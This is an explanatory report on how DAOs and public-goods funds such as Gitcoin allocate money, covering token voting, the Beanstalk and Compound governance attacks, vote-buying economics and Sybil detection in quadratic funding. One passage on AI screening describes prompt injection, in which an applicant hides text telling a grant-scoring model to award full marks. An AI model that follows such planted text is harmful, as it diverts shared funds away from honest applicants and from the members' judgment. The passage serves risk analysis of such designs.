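# Can AI safely help allocate shared funds in decentralised organisations and public-goods funding?

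## How shared funds are allocated, and what would count as safe

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its rules and money in programs on a blockchain and changes both by members' vote. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers so that no single computer can rewrite it unnoticed. The programs, called smart contracts, carry out instructions such as payments without waiting for a person's approval. The assets the contracts control make up the DAO's treasury. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, puts the assets in all DAO treasuries at around $21.5 billion in May 2023. Some of the largest treasuries belong to DAOs that run lending or trading services, but other DAOs pay for scientific research, art or free software.

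Members vote with tokens, which they can usually buy and sell on a market. Under token voting, each token counts as one vote, so a member with 3 million tokens outvotes a thousand members with 2,000 each. Shareholders' meetings work the same way, but a DAO has no board or managers to make the daily decisions. Members who do not want to follow every ballot can often assign their voting power to a delegate, a person or program that votes for them. They keep their tokens and can take the voting power back. Nearly half of DAOs allow delegation, according to *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025).

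### One grant, from proposal to payment

Suppose a developer who maintains a free software library asks a DAO for $50,000. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual route: a proposal is submitted, discussed and voted on, the result is checked against preset minimums, and the proposal is carried out if it passes; some DAOs also include a period for objections.

The developer, or a member with the right to make proposals, posts the request. Members debate it in a public forum, where weak proposals are often revised or withdrawn. The proposer then drafts the ballot, including the wording and order of the choices. The proposal passes if a minimum amount of voting power takes part (the quorum) and the "yes" side reaches a threshold, commonly a majority. In a DAO with 100 million tokens and a quorum of 4 million, a ballot that draws 5 million votes can pass with 3 million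 in favour, or 3% of all tokens. If no one else votes, one holder with 4 million tokens can meet the quorum and approve the grant.

How the money leaves the treasury depends on where the vote took place. After a vote on the blockchain, a smart contract can release the payment automatically. Such votes incur high transaction fees, and most DAOs now vote on outside platforms, of which Snapshot is the largest. According to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026), trusted members typically carry out the results of these outside votes. They may use a multi-signature wallet, which releases funds only after several key-holders sign. These members can block a disastrous decision, but they could also refuse to carry out a good one.

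### Why public goods need a different process

The developer's library is a public good because many people use it without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Suppose it saves each of 1,000 firms $100 a year and costs $20,000 a year to maintain. Together the firms gain $100,000, five times the cost, but no single firm gains enough to cover the bill, and each can use the library whether or not it contributes. Every firm therefore does best by waiting for the others to pay, which economists call free riding, and the maintainer may end up with nothing.

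A funding round is meant to get around this problem. A sponsor, such as a DAO, company or foundation, sets aside a pool of money for a fixed period, projects apply, and a published rule divides the pool. The pool supplies the missing money but does not show which projects deserve it, and the main designs rely on different sources for that information. Quadratic funding divides a matching pool so that many small donors count for more than one large donor. Retroactive funding pays projects for value they have already delivered.

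Either way, the round attracts a new kind of free rider, the applicant who invents users, donors or achievements. Unlike the firm that declined to pay for the library, this applicant takes money from others, and the incentive to do so grows with the size of the pool.

### Who votes, and with how much power

Published turnout figures for DAOs range from about 1% to about 10%, largely because some count voters and others count tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which active voters had fallen to 1–2% of eligible voters in the latest ballots studied. It also reports that, on average, less than 10% of tokens are used in votes at Uniswap and Compound, two large financial DAOs. If big holders vote more often than small ones, turnout in the same ballot will be higher when measured by tokens than by voters.

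Turnout figures also differ depending on which average is used. In a sample of nearly 3,000 proposals, *Centralised Governance in Decentralised Organisations* reports mean participation of 6.3% of eligible votes per proposal, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. A few well-attended ballots pull up that mean, and the median is only 2.2%. The number of voters per proposal is similarly skewed, with a mean of 2,369 and a median of 86, so the median is a better guide to a typical grant vote.

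Turnout also depends on which tokens are eligible to vote. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined the contracts of 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using token data from September 2025. In the 36 that require holders to register before voting, an average of 21% of outstanding tokens (those outside the treasury that their owners can already use) were registered. This is the maximum possible turnout. If a third of registered tokens vote, a report could truthfully give turnout as either 33% (of registered tokens) or 7% (of outstanding tokens).

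Concentration figures need the same care. Three of them describe three stages in the life of a vote:

- *Ownership.* Born and colleagues found that the 100 largest holders had over 80% of the tokens in four financial DAOs, in data from November 2022 and May 2023.
- *Potential voting power.* In 39 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, the top ten holders had more than half.
- *Votes actually cast.* In *Centralised Governance in Decentralised Organisations*, voters with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal supplied 76% of the total on average, and the largest single voter supplied 37.5%.

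All three are based on blockchain addresses rather than people. An exchange's address may hold tokens for thousands of customers, so counting addresses can overstate concentration. It can also understate concentration when one person spreads tokens over several addresses or when separate holders always want the same thing. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, argue for treating voters with closely aligned interests as one bloc. Even with such corrections, a median of 86 voters is unlikely to represent a broad electorate. *Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024), a study of Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap, found that in most votes a quite small group of active voters could have changed the result.

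Delegation has a mixed record. It lets absent members' votes count, but *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that, as DAOs now practise it, it often makes inequality worse. Pahari and colleagues compared the power of the ten largest delegated voters with that of the ten largest direct voters. The two groups held nearly equal power in about 40% of the DAOs with delegation. In a fifth of the DAOs studied, the gap exceeded five percentage points, and at Gitcoin, a DAO that funds public goods, it reached 19.5. One cause is that most wallets can delegate only to a single address, so members cannot split their votes among several delegates.

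### The jobs AI can take

AI could help where few members vote and proposals are long, but its possible uses would give it quite different amounts of power. *Slaying the Dragon* describes agents that would watch for relevant ballots, alert the member, or vote according to preferences set in advance. It also cites Ailve DAO as an attempt to have an AI manage proposals, vote and pay out funds.

| Job | What the AI produces | What people still decide |
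|---|---|---|
| Summarise | A digest of a proposal and its debate | Everything, though perhaps from the digest alone |
| Screen | A list of applications that meet the rules | Which of the remaining projects to fund |
| Detect fraud | Warnings about suspicious accounts or claims | Whether to act on each warning |
| Score | A rating or ranking of projects | How ratings turn into money |
| Vote | A ballot, with its own or a member's voting power | The other ballots |
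| Pay | A transfer from the treasury | Nothing, unless a person must approve it |

In a human-only design, people decide. In a mixed design, people and AI share the decision. In a fully automated design, the AI's output moves the money with no human check. A DAO can use the same AI tool for the same job in either a mixed or a fully automated design. For example, a fraud detector that sends its warnings to a reviewer is part of a mixed design, but if it triggers a contract that cuts off payment at once, the process is fully automated for the accounts it flags. The process is also fully automated when a formula converts a scoring model's scores directly into grants. A smart contract that pays automatically after people vote is still part of a human-only design, because it only carries out their decision.

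The kind of AI also matters. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) sort blockchain agents into assistive, semi-automatic and automatic ones, and point out that agents have become harder to verify as they have become able to handle more kinds of task. Engineers can prove that a simple rule-based program meets its specification, but they cannot yet do this for a large language model, the sort of system a DAO would want for reading grant applications.

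Language models doing that job are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in material an AI reads so that the AI follows the text's author instead of its operator. For example, an applicant might add a line, invisible to human readers, that tells the model to give the project full marks. The model receives both its operator's instructions and the applicant's words as text, and it has no fully reliable way to keep them apart. Every job in the table that involves reading claimants' own words carries this risk, but what an attacker can gain depends on the job. A distorted summary helps the attacker only if it gets past a human reader, whereas an AI that makes payments can be deceived into sending the money itself.

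### Four tests of safety

An allocation process needs more than secure contracts and popular support to be safe, because a contract can work as intended while carrying out a foolish decision, including a popular one that empties the treasury. For the purpose of comparing designs, a process counts as safe if it passes four tests.

**Gaming.** Cheating must cost more than it can be expected to earn. If an attack costs C (penalties included), succeeds with probability p and brings in G, a profit-seeking attacker stays away when C is greater than p × G. An attacker who buys votes can resell the tokens afterwards, so C is less than their purchase price. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs in which ten relied on buying tokens on the open market. Since G grows with the treasury while C may not, a DAO can start to fail this test as it gets richer. Prompt injection lowers C because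 the attacker may need to do little more than write a paragraph.

The **damage** from a wrong decision must be limited, and someone must be able to reverse the decision. Caps, waiting periods and instalments limit the damage. If the developer's $50,000 is paid in five equal parts, discovering a fraud after the first payment limits the loss to $10,000. Reversal is harder, because blockchains are designed to make records permanent. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known exception. In 2016 a hacker exploited a bug in an organisation named The DAO and drained a large sum. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the outcome and return the funds, but a minority refused and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. The reversal split the whole network, and no ordinary grant programme can count on getting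 one.

**Judgment.** Allocations must follow the members' considered judgment, meaning what they would choose if they had the relevant facts and time to weigh them. Nobody can observe this directly, and a vote count is weaker evidence of it than it seems. In a study of 127,281 Snapshot proposals, Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier found that the option the proposer voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. In the ballots where the researchers could separate out the proposer's own tokens, those tokens accounted for about a third of the advantage. The rest came from other voters, who by default can see the proposer's vote and the running tally. This association doesn't prove that they deferred to the proposer, and some may have had good reason to defer if the proposer was better informed. But an AI that learns to reproduce past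 votes would learn any deference along with the judgment.

**Accountability.** Anyone harmed by a decision must be able to contest it, and someone must answer for it. DAOs run only by humans do not automatically meet this standard. Born and colleagues, for example, could not identify about a third of the top voters in their sample. Using an AI makes accountability harder if its operator, its developer and the members who adopted it can each blame the others.

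A measure that improves one of these can worsen another. Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens for weeks or years, so that an attacker cannot buy tokens, use the votes to loot the treasury and sell the next day. Pahari and colleagues found no token-buying attack on any DAO that does this, which suggests that locking helps prevent gaming. But members dislike having their money tied up, and many hand their tokens to intermediaries that lock them and keep the votes. One such intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power at Curve, a large trading service, and its decisions are poor evidence of what Curve's members think. Identity checks have a similar drawback. Goldfinch, a lending DAO, verifies who its voters are, which makes it possible to hold them to account, but only 0.43% of its tokens are registered to vote.

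Acting quickly can limit damage, but it leaves less time for judgment. When a bank failure in March 2023 threatened the reserves behind MakerDAO's currency, members proposed, approved and enacted emergency limits within 48 hours, according to Born and colleagues. A long objection period would have protected dissenters but left the treasury exposed. AI scoring involves a different tradeoff, between accountability and gaming. A rejected applicant needs to know how the model reached its score in order to contest it, but later applicants can use the same explanation to work out what to fake.

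## Token voting by people: the Beanstalk and Compound votes

Both votes took place in human-only designs. At Beanstalk, in April 2022, one attacker borrowed enough votes to drain the organisation's funds in a single transaction. At Compound, in July 2024, a group of token holders who had spent four months gathering votes won a treasury transfer over the objections of most other active members.

### Beanstalk: votes on loan for one transaction

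Beanstalk issued a stablecoin called Bean, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a price of one dollar. Members earned voting power by depositing Beans or certain related tokens. Under an emergency rule, a proposal could take effect as soon as it had been public for 24 hours and had two thirds of the voting power behind it.

According to the security firm Verichains, the attacker first qualified as a proposer by swapping 73 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $220,000, for about 213,000 Beans. The attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but its code sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.

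A day later the attacker took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction, so lenders risk almost nothing and ask for no collateral. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, a reconstruction by another security firm, gives the sequence:

1. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion in three dollar-linked currencies, plus smaller sums in Beans and a fourth currency.
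2. The attacker converted the money into tokens that carried votes at Beanstalk and deposited them.
3. With these votes, support for the proposal rose above 78%.
4. The attacker triggered the emergency rule, and the contract handed over the assets.
5. The attacker repaid the loans out of the proceeds and kept the rest.

The three main loans cost about $0.9 million in fees. The attacker kept 24,830 ether, worth about $76 million, and sent $250,000 to a Ukrainian appeal. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the developers' own statement, put the theft at about $77 million in assets other than Beanstalk's own. The more commonly cited figure of $182 million is an estimate of the total damage. The attacker also took about 36 million Beans, which the developers later destroyed. The price of a Bean fell from $1 to about $0.22.

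The emergency rule's 24-hour delay began when the proposal was made, so the payment could immediately follow the vote. Members could see the proposal during those 24 hours, but it had little support until the votes and the payment came at the same time. If the rule had required a gap of even one block (about 12 seconds) between the vote and the payment, the loan would have fallen due before the stolen money arrived.

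The flaw may have been new to the developers, who called it "previously-unknown", but *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had already described a similar attack on Maker, the DAO behind another stablecoin. The main obstacle at the time was that flash lenders did not hold enough money. A professional audit had also missed the problem. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the auditor, Omniscia, said that the code in use differed from the code it had checked, which the developers disputed.

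### Compound: a majority bought in four months

Compound is a lending service whose members vote with a token, COMP. In May 2024 a trader known only as Humpy, with a group called the Golden Boys, asked the DAO to invest 92,000 COMP in goldCOMP, a fund the group ran. The members refused, and refused again when the group repeated the request in July. Nine days later the group asked for more than five times as much.

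| Proposal | Submitted (2024) | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 6 May | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 279 | 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 289 | 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) reported these counts in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* and also traced the winning votes. They found 29 addresses that had held almost no COMP before late March. By the end of July, these addresses had received about 560,000 COMP through four exchanges and borrowed another 118,089 from Compound itself. The borrowed tokens alone were more than twice the winning margin of 48,555.

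The timing of the votes mattered as much as their number, because the group cast 82% of the "yes" votes in the last 34 minutes, when opponents had good reason to think they had won and little time to respond. In May, opponents had cast 710,978 votes, which would have defeated Proposal 289. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues suspect that the second proposal was a test of how many votes the opposition could raise. Only 57 addresses voted on the third proposal, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*.

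The 499,000 COMP were worth about $24 million. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), the public record of the proposal, puts this amount at 5% of the COMP in the treasury, and many news reports repeated the figure. But the group had also described its first request, for 92,000 COMP, as 5%. If that was right, the third request, for 499,000 COMP, was about 27%, close to the quarter reported in Bankless' *Compound Reels as Whale Voter Dominates DAO*.

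Humpy denied that this was an attack. The group had acquired its tokens openly and won under the same rules as everyone else, and in Humpy's view it had only asked for an investment. The proposal also contained safeguards. The COMP would go into a contract, and the group could invest or withdraw it only after Compound's voters had enabled the relevant power. Earnings would return to Compound by a fixed route. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) quotes Ogle, who was named as one of the key-holders for the group's wallet. He had not known about the vote but said he would be surprised if the group meant harm.

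The objections mainly concerned control. The ballot that released the money also activated the group's power to invest it. Wintermute Governance pointed out that the DAO could not take the money back by itself. It would have to vote for a withdrawal and then trust the group to carry it out. The group could also choose who voted with the COMP deposited from the DAO's treasury, which would have helped it win the next vote. The deposit would have raised the group's share of all COMP from 6% to 11%, by the estimate of alextnetto.eth and colleagues. Bryan Colligan, who led Compound's growth programme, thought that better returns were available elsewhere.

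Humpy had a good case under the rules, since Compound did not forbid buying tokens to gain votes. But the result was poor evidence of the members' considered judgment. The same basic idea had lost by more than seven to one in May and nearly five to one in mid-July, and the main change since then was who held the tokens.

The money never moved. On 29 July Colligan offered a programme that would pay 30% of Compound's current and future reserves to members who staked their COMP (deposited it for a reward), if Humpy cancelled the proposal at once. According to The Defiant, Humpy had asked for such a programme, and the offer was due to expire that night. Humpy accepted, but members still had to approve the payments. In August they voted to let a guardian cancel harmful proposals, with 1,398,783 votes in favour and none against, more than both sides together had cast on Proposal 289.

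### What it costs to buy a vote

An attack is profitable when its expected gain, p × G, exceeds its cost, C. For a token vote, C depends on how many votes the attacker needs and what it costs to hold each one through the ballot. The attacker must outvote the usual opposition and reach the quorum. G is the part of the treasury that one proposal can move, excluding the DAO's own tokens, which are likely to lose value after an attack.

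Suppose a DAO's tokens sell for $10, opponents of a bad proposal usually cast 400,000 votes, and the treasury holds $3 million in stablecoins. The quorum is lower than 400,000. The attacker wants 500,000 votes, to be safe. They cost $5 million, so the DAO looks secure. But the attacker can resell them, or never buy them at all:

| Method | Cost of 500,000 votes | Attack pays if the chance of success is above |
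|---|---|---|
| Buy, then resell at a 30% loss, with 2% in trading fees | $1.6 million | 53% |
| Borrow for two weeks at 10% a year | about $19,000 | 0.6% |
| Flash loan with a 0.09% fee | $4,500 | 0.15% |

An ordinary borrower must also put up collateral, so the second method requires wealth but spends very little of it. The third works only if the DAO counts votes and pays out within one transaction. Higher turnout makes buying votes much more expensive. If opponents usually cast 1 million votes and the attacker needs 1.1 million, buying and reselling tokens costs about $3.5 million, more than the treasury holds, but borrowing them still costs only about $42,000.

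At Compound, the winning votes were worth roughly $33 million at the time, more than the $24 million at stake. But the group still owned most of the tokens after the vote. CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) reports that COMP fell by 6.7%, which implies a paper loss of about $1.8 million on the tokens that had come through exchanges. Votes at Compound had been even cheaper during two earlier periods described in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023), when Compound's rewards for borrowers exceeded the interest on COMP, so people in effect earned money by borrowing votes.

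In *SoK*, a survey of 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) compared treasuries with the price of votes at 26 DAOs in March 2024. Ampleforth's treasury, excluding the DAO's own tokens, was worth about five times as much as all the votes that members had delegated. Gitcoin's was worth 41% as much. The researchers argue that if a treasury is worth more than half as much as the delegated votes, a bare majority of those voters could gain by dividing it among themselves, and no outsider would need to buy anything.

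An attacker can also profit without getting the treasury. In November 2023, an attacker tried to seize the remaining assets of Indexed Finance, a small DAO in decline. The members could stop the attack only by passing a proposal of their own, which would have locked the assets away for good. The attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Like the deal with Humpy, this payment makes the next attempt more attractive.

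### Defences and their costs

| Defence | Main cost | Effect at Beanstalk | Effect at Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between vote and payment | Slower response to emergencies | Would have stopped the attack | Already in place, but too short for a second vote |
| Veto council | A few people can overrule the majority | Could have cancelled the proposal in its first 24 hours, if someone had read the code | Could have cancelled the transfer |
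| Higher quorum | Ordinary proposals fail when few members vote | None, because the loan supplied the votes | Little, unless set very high |
| Locked tokens | Members cannot sell when they want to | Would have ruled out the flash loan | Would have made the borrowed votes costly |
| Spending cap | Large projects need several votes | Would have limited the loss | Would have blocked or reduced the transfer |
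| Extra voting time after a late swing | A few more days per contested ballot | None | Would probably have defeated the proposal |

A delay between passing a proposal and carrying it out is useful only if someone can act before it ends. Compound's delay was two days. About an hour after Proposal 289 passed, a member submitted a counter-proposal to transfer control of the waiting stage to a group of trusted members. But a new proposal had to wait about 44 hours before voting opened, the voting took nearly three days, and then the two-day delay applied again. Proposal 289's transfer would have gone through several days before the counter-proposal could take effect. The delay did leave time to negotiate, and it lets users who dislike a decision withdraw their money before it takes effect. Nine of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined vote on the blockchain with no such delay.

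**Vetoes** have the best record against bought votes. Five of ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens failed, and Pahari and colleagues report that in each of those five someone had the power to block the proposal. A veto only helps if someone uses it, and the vetoer at Yuan Finance let a malicious proposal through. At Venus, a lending service, the vetoer cancelled a takeover that most of the registered votes supported, which saved the treasury but also showed that a majority there could be overruled. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) gave Compound five out of five for decentralisation in crisis management, partly because no insiders had special privileges. In the Compound vote a year later, nobody could cancel the proposal once it had passed, so the DAO could only negotiate.

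The DAO behind ENS, a naming service for Ethereum addresses, adopted a weaker form of veto. It assigned 4 million votes to a contract that can only vote "no", which makes a takeover more expensive without letting anyone use those votes to spend the treasury. The DAO later added a security council.

Raising the quorum would have done little at Compound, because the group's own votes far exceeded the required 400,000. A quorum of 700,000 would have stopped Proposal 289, but the group was fewer than 18,000 votes short of that and could have bought them. A quorum of 1 million might have been out of its reach, but it would have blocked most ordinary proposals, which rarely drew that many votes.

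**Locking** tokens prevents the use of flash loans and makes ordinary loans last longer, which increases the interest borrowers owe. It would have hindered Humpy's group less, since the group had already held many of the tokens it bought for months. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which voting power depends on both how many tokens a member holds and how long they have held them. A flash borrower would then get almost no votes, and members could still sell their tokens.

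**Spending caps** reduce G. With a cap of $500,000 per proposal, the attacker in the example could no longer profit by buying tokens at a cost of $1.6 million. Borrowing would still be profitable if the chance of success were above 4%. The attacker could also submit another proposal the following week, so total spending over time needs a limit too. Votes must not be able to change the cap, because a proposal that can rewrite the contracts can remove it.

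The easiest remedy for Compound would have been a rule against late swings in the vote. On the last day of voting, Lido, a large Ethereum service, accepts only votes against a proposal. Three other DAOs extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches quorum late. Either rule gives absent opponents a reason to come back. Neither would have made a difference at Beanstalk, where the vote and the payment happened together.

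### Since 2024

The survey of 28 incidents stops in 2024, and Pahari and colleagues add only the Compound vote, so neither study can show whether such attacks became more or less common in 2025 and 2026. Justin Sun, a crypto entrepreneur, allegedly borrowed tokens to influence votes at Maker and Compound in early 2022, and *Balancing Security and Liquidity* lists an attack with borrowed votes as late as 2024, so the Beanstalk and Compound cases don't show that patient buying has replaced borrowing.

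These weaknesses were widespread. Using contracts and documents mostly from 2024, Pahari and colleagues found that 15 of 48 large DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal, and that all but four were open to last-minute voting of the kind used at Compound. Seven had both weaknesses and tokens that anyone could buy in large quantities: Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex. Some may have changed their rules since. Compound still has a group that can pause the service in an emergency. In late 2025 its members extended the group's mandate to the end of 2026, as cylon and PGov (2025) had proposed in *Renewing the Community Multisig*.

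## Quadratic funding at Gitcoin: small donors, fake accounts and machine detection

Humpy's group won at Compound because votes came with tokens, which were for sale. Quadratic funding makes a result harder to buy openly because it favours many donors over large sums, but it rewards anyone who can pose as many donors. Gitcoin began running funding rounds in 2019 and has tried identity scores, a machine-learning detector and a new formula to keep fake donors from taking the money.

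### How the match works

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed the rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. Take the square root of each donation to a project, add up the roots and square the sum. If the donations are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project's ideal total is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the match is this total less the donations themselves. Four projects that each raise $100 can earn very different matches:

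| Donations | Ideal total | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of $100 | 10² = $100 | $0 |
| 4 of $25 | 20² = $400 | $300 |
| 25 of $4 | 50² = $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 100 of $1 | 100² = $10,000 | $9,900 |

The match comes from pairs of donors, so a project with only one donor gets no match. Multiplying out the square shows that each pair of people who give $1 each adds $2 to the match. A hundred such donors form 4,950 pairs, which produces a match of $9,900.

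The rule is meant to counter free riding. In the earlier example, a software library has 1,000 user firms and costs $20,000 a year. With ordinary donations, an extra dollar from one firm adds a dollar to the budget. Under the quadratic rule, if all the firms give equally, a small increase by one of them adds about 1,000 times as much. Two cents from each firm, $20 in all, would bring the total to $20,000. The sponsor would pay the other $19,980, using the donations as evidence of what people want.

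Buterin and colleagues also prove that the total is optimal if donors are selfish, act independently and ignore the cost of the matching money. A donor keeps giving until giving one more dollar would bring her only a dollar of benefit. At that point, her benefit from another dollar of project funding equals her share of the sum of square roots. The shares add up to one, so another dollar for the project is worth a dollar to all the donors together.

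Few sponsors can pay the full match. Buterin and colleagues calculate that if a fund can afford only a tenth of it, funding stops when another dollar would still be worth about $10 to the beneficiaries. Gitcoin scales all matches in a round by the same factor so that they add up to the fund. An increase in one project's match therefore reduces the matches for the others.

### One person with a hundred accounts

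Suppose a $6,000 matching fund has three applicants. Projects B and C each have 100 donors who give $1 each, and project A's only donor is its owner, who gives $100. B and C receive $3,000 each from the fund, and A gets no match.

Now the owner splits the same $100 among 100 accounts. The formula treats A like the others, so each project receives $2,000, and B and C each lose $1,000. The owner gets the $100 back because it was a donation to the owner's own project, so the accounts are the only cost. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many to gain votes or matching money. It is profitable here if each account costs less than $20 to create and disguise.

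Buterin and colleagues warned that the first fraudster would empty a system without effective identity checks. In their example, a fund pays a tenth of the ideal total, and a fraudster with 20 identities doubles her money. Gitcoin's terms are more generous because a project keeps all its donations and receives the match on top, so even a small match is a profit for a cheat whose fake accounts cost less than the match.

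Identity checks cannot stop collusion, because the owner of A could give $1 to each of 100 real people and ask them to donate it. Every donor would pass the checks and A would receive the same $2,000 match, though the owner might have to pay the donors for the favour. The formula uses only the amount each account gives, which is the same whether the accounts are fake or belong to real people.

Colluders have a reason to cheat each other. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who give $1,000 each to a joint project, receive $1 million and divide it equally, for a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly keeps the $1,000 lowers everyone's payout by $199, and so ends up $801 better off. Such a conspiracy should fail unless its organiser can see who paid, which is possible when donations are made on a public blockchain.

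Groups can distort the result without colluding. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) imagine one project that benefits two people and another that benefits one. If that one person has many friends who donate out of kindness, the second project's share grows with the number of friends, towards the whole fund. They also interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds. Six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects, and one said that some applicants were better at marketing than at building.

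### Identity scores and a detector

Gitcoin's first fund, in 2019, held $25,000 and drew 200 donors, according to *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (Gitcoin, 2026). By round 14, in 2022, there were 44,886 donors, too many for staff to check one by one.

Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* describes two defences that ran side by side. One was an identity score, which donors could raise by linking accounts at services such as GitHub and Google, or at registries that try to confirm that each member is a distinct person. An unverified donor's gift counted at 50% in the match, and a fully verified donor's at up to 150%. The score later moved to Gitcoin Passport, which collects such evidence in one place. To weight this evidence, Gitcoin's fraud team searched 37 billion combinations for the one that best separated the accounts its reviewers had called fake from the rest.

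The other defence was a detector for fake accounts. Paid reviewers judged samples of accounts, a machine-learning model learned from their verdicts, and fixed rules caught further suspicious patterns. Donations from flagged accounts no longer counted towards the match. According to Bernardineli's *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (2021), the most useful clues at the time were clusters of accounts on the same internet address and the date on which a donor's GitHub account was created. The team could also set how aggressively the model flagged accounts. A setting of 50% aimed for the greatest overall accuracy. Gitcoin used a lower setting, 30%, which reduced false alarms.

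Reviewers' verdicts on the samples also gave an estimate of how many fakes there were in all:

| Round | Share of donors flagged | Estimated share of fakes (95% interval) | Flagged accounts as a percentage of estimated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (2021) | 5.3% | 6.4% (3.6–9.3%) | 83% |
| 12 (2021) | 27.9% | 16.4% (14.5–18.3%) | 170% |
| 13 (2022) | 11.9% | 14.1% (12.8–15.4%) | 84% |
| 14 (2022) | 35.8% | 22.1% (19.1–25.1%) | 162% |

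The last column divides the number of flagged accounts by the number of fake ones, so it overstates the detection rate when real donors are flagged by mistake. Bernardineli wrote that the process caught about 83% of fake users in round 11, but this would be true only if every flagged account was fake. In an example from Gitcoin's brief, 20 of 100 donors are fake, and a detector flags 15 donors, two of them wrongly. The ratio in the table would be 75%, but the detector has caught only 13 of the 20 fakes, or 65%.

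A ratio above 100% is worse, because it means that the process must have flagged genuine donors. In round 14 it flagged 16,073 accounts, when an estimated 9,916 accounts were fake. Even if it caught every fake, about 6,200 of the flagged accounts were genuine, which is 38% of those flagged and nearly 18% of all genuine donors. Each fake it missed would add one more genuine donor to that count. Any mistakes the reviewers made would carry over into these numbers, since the reviewers also had to infer from an account's data whether a separate person was behind it.

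Gitcoin attributed the extra flags partly to a budget cut. Reviewers made about 12,000 evaluations for $17,050 in round 13, and 3,000 for $3,000 in round 14. With fewer human verdicts and more flags from fixed rules, the model's flags came to follow those rules. The cut saved $10,000 to $15,000 that season, but Gitcoin estimated that it left 4,833 flags less certain than they could have been. Gitcoin still thought the extra flags had probably made little difference to the final grants.

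Gitcoin combined automated detection with human review, but people looked closely at few of the cases. Reviewers made only 641 of round 14's flags, and the rules and the model produced the other 96%. The stewards, Gitcoin's elected representatives, then approved the sanctions together with the results of the whole round.

### How much money was at stake

Published figures for the money lost to fake donors are patchy. For round 11, Bernardineli put the "fraud tax", the cost of the flagged accounts to the matching fund, at $5,787 out of $950,000, or 0.61%. That is just over three times the $1,750 Gitcoin paid its reviewers in the same round. The fraud tax doesn't measure the detector's value, though, because nobody knows how many more people would have cheated without it.

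For round 14, Gitcoin reported a much larger figure of $879,000 in fraud tax "mitigated". This matches the total that the flagged accounts had donated, so it is probably not an estimate of matching money saved. The two amounts can differ widely, as in round 11, when the flagged accounts had donated about $606,000, a hundred times the fraud tax.

Many of the fake donors in round 14 were hoping for an airdrop, not matching funds. An airdrop is a batch of free tokens that a project may later give its past supporters, and donating from more accounts would bring a person more shares. Gitcoin allowed people to donate for this reason from one account but not from several. The additional accounts still pulled matching money towards the projects they donated to.

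Because the match depends on pairs of donors, even an imperfect detector can greatly reduce the money lost to false accounts. If Gitcoin had caught 80 of the 100 false accounts in the example above, the remaining 20 would have formed only 190 pairs instead of 4,950, and project A would have received about $113 instead of $2,000. Wrongly flagging genuine donors also reduces the match disproportionately. If project B lost 18 of its 100 real donors, its match before scaling would fall by a third. That would matter little if every project were affected equally, but false alarms are likely to cluster, for instance on a project whose supporters are new to the platform.

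### Attackers, newcomers and appeals

Attackers who know which clues the detector uses can avoid them by buying or preparing GitHub accounts months in advance and connecting through different internet addresses. But twenty students who share a university network and have just joined GitHub to support a classmate's project will look like a Sybil attack. A detector that relies on such clues can therefore block careless cheats and honest beginners while missing patient cheats. Retraining helps only if reviewers keep finding the new patterns, and Gitcoin cut back on that work in round 14.

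Stricter identity checks make donors do more before they can donate. Gitcoin's brief imagines 100 would-be donors, of whom only 20 complete every check and another 20 complete some. Most of the influence in the round would then go to 20 people, partly because they were willing to complete the checks, although the formula was meant to spread influence widely. The fraud team preferred to let everyone in and remove likely fakes afterwards. That approach makes sense only if the removals are accurate, and many of those in round 14 were inaccurate.

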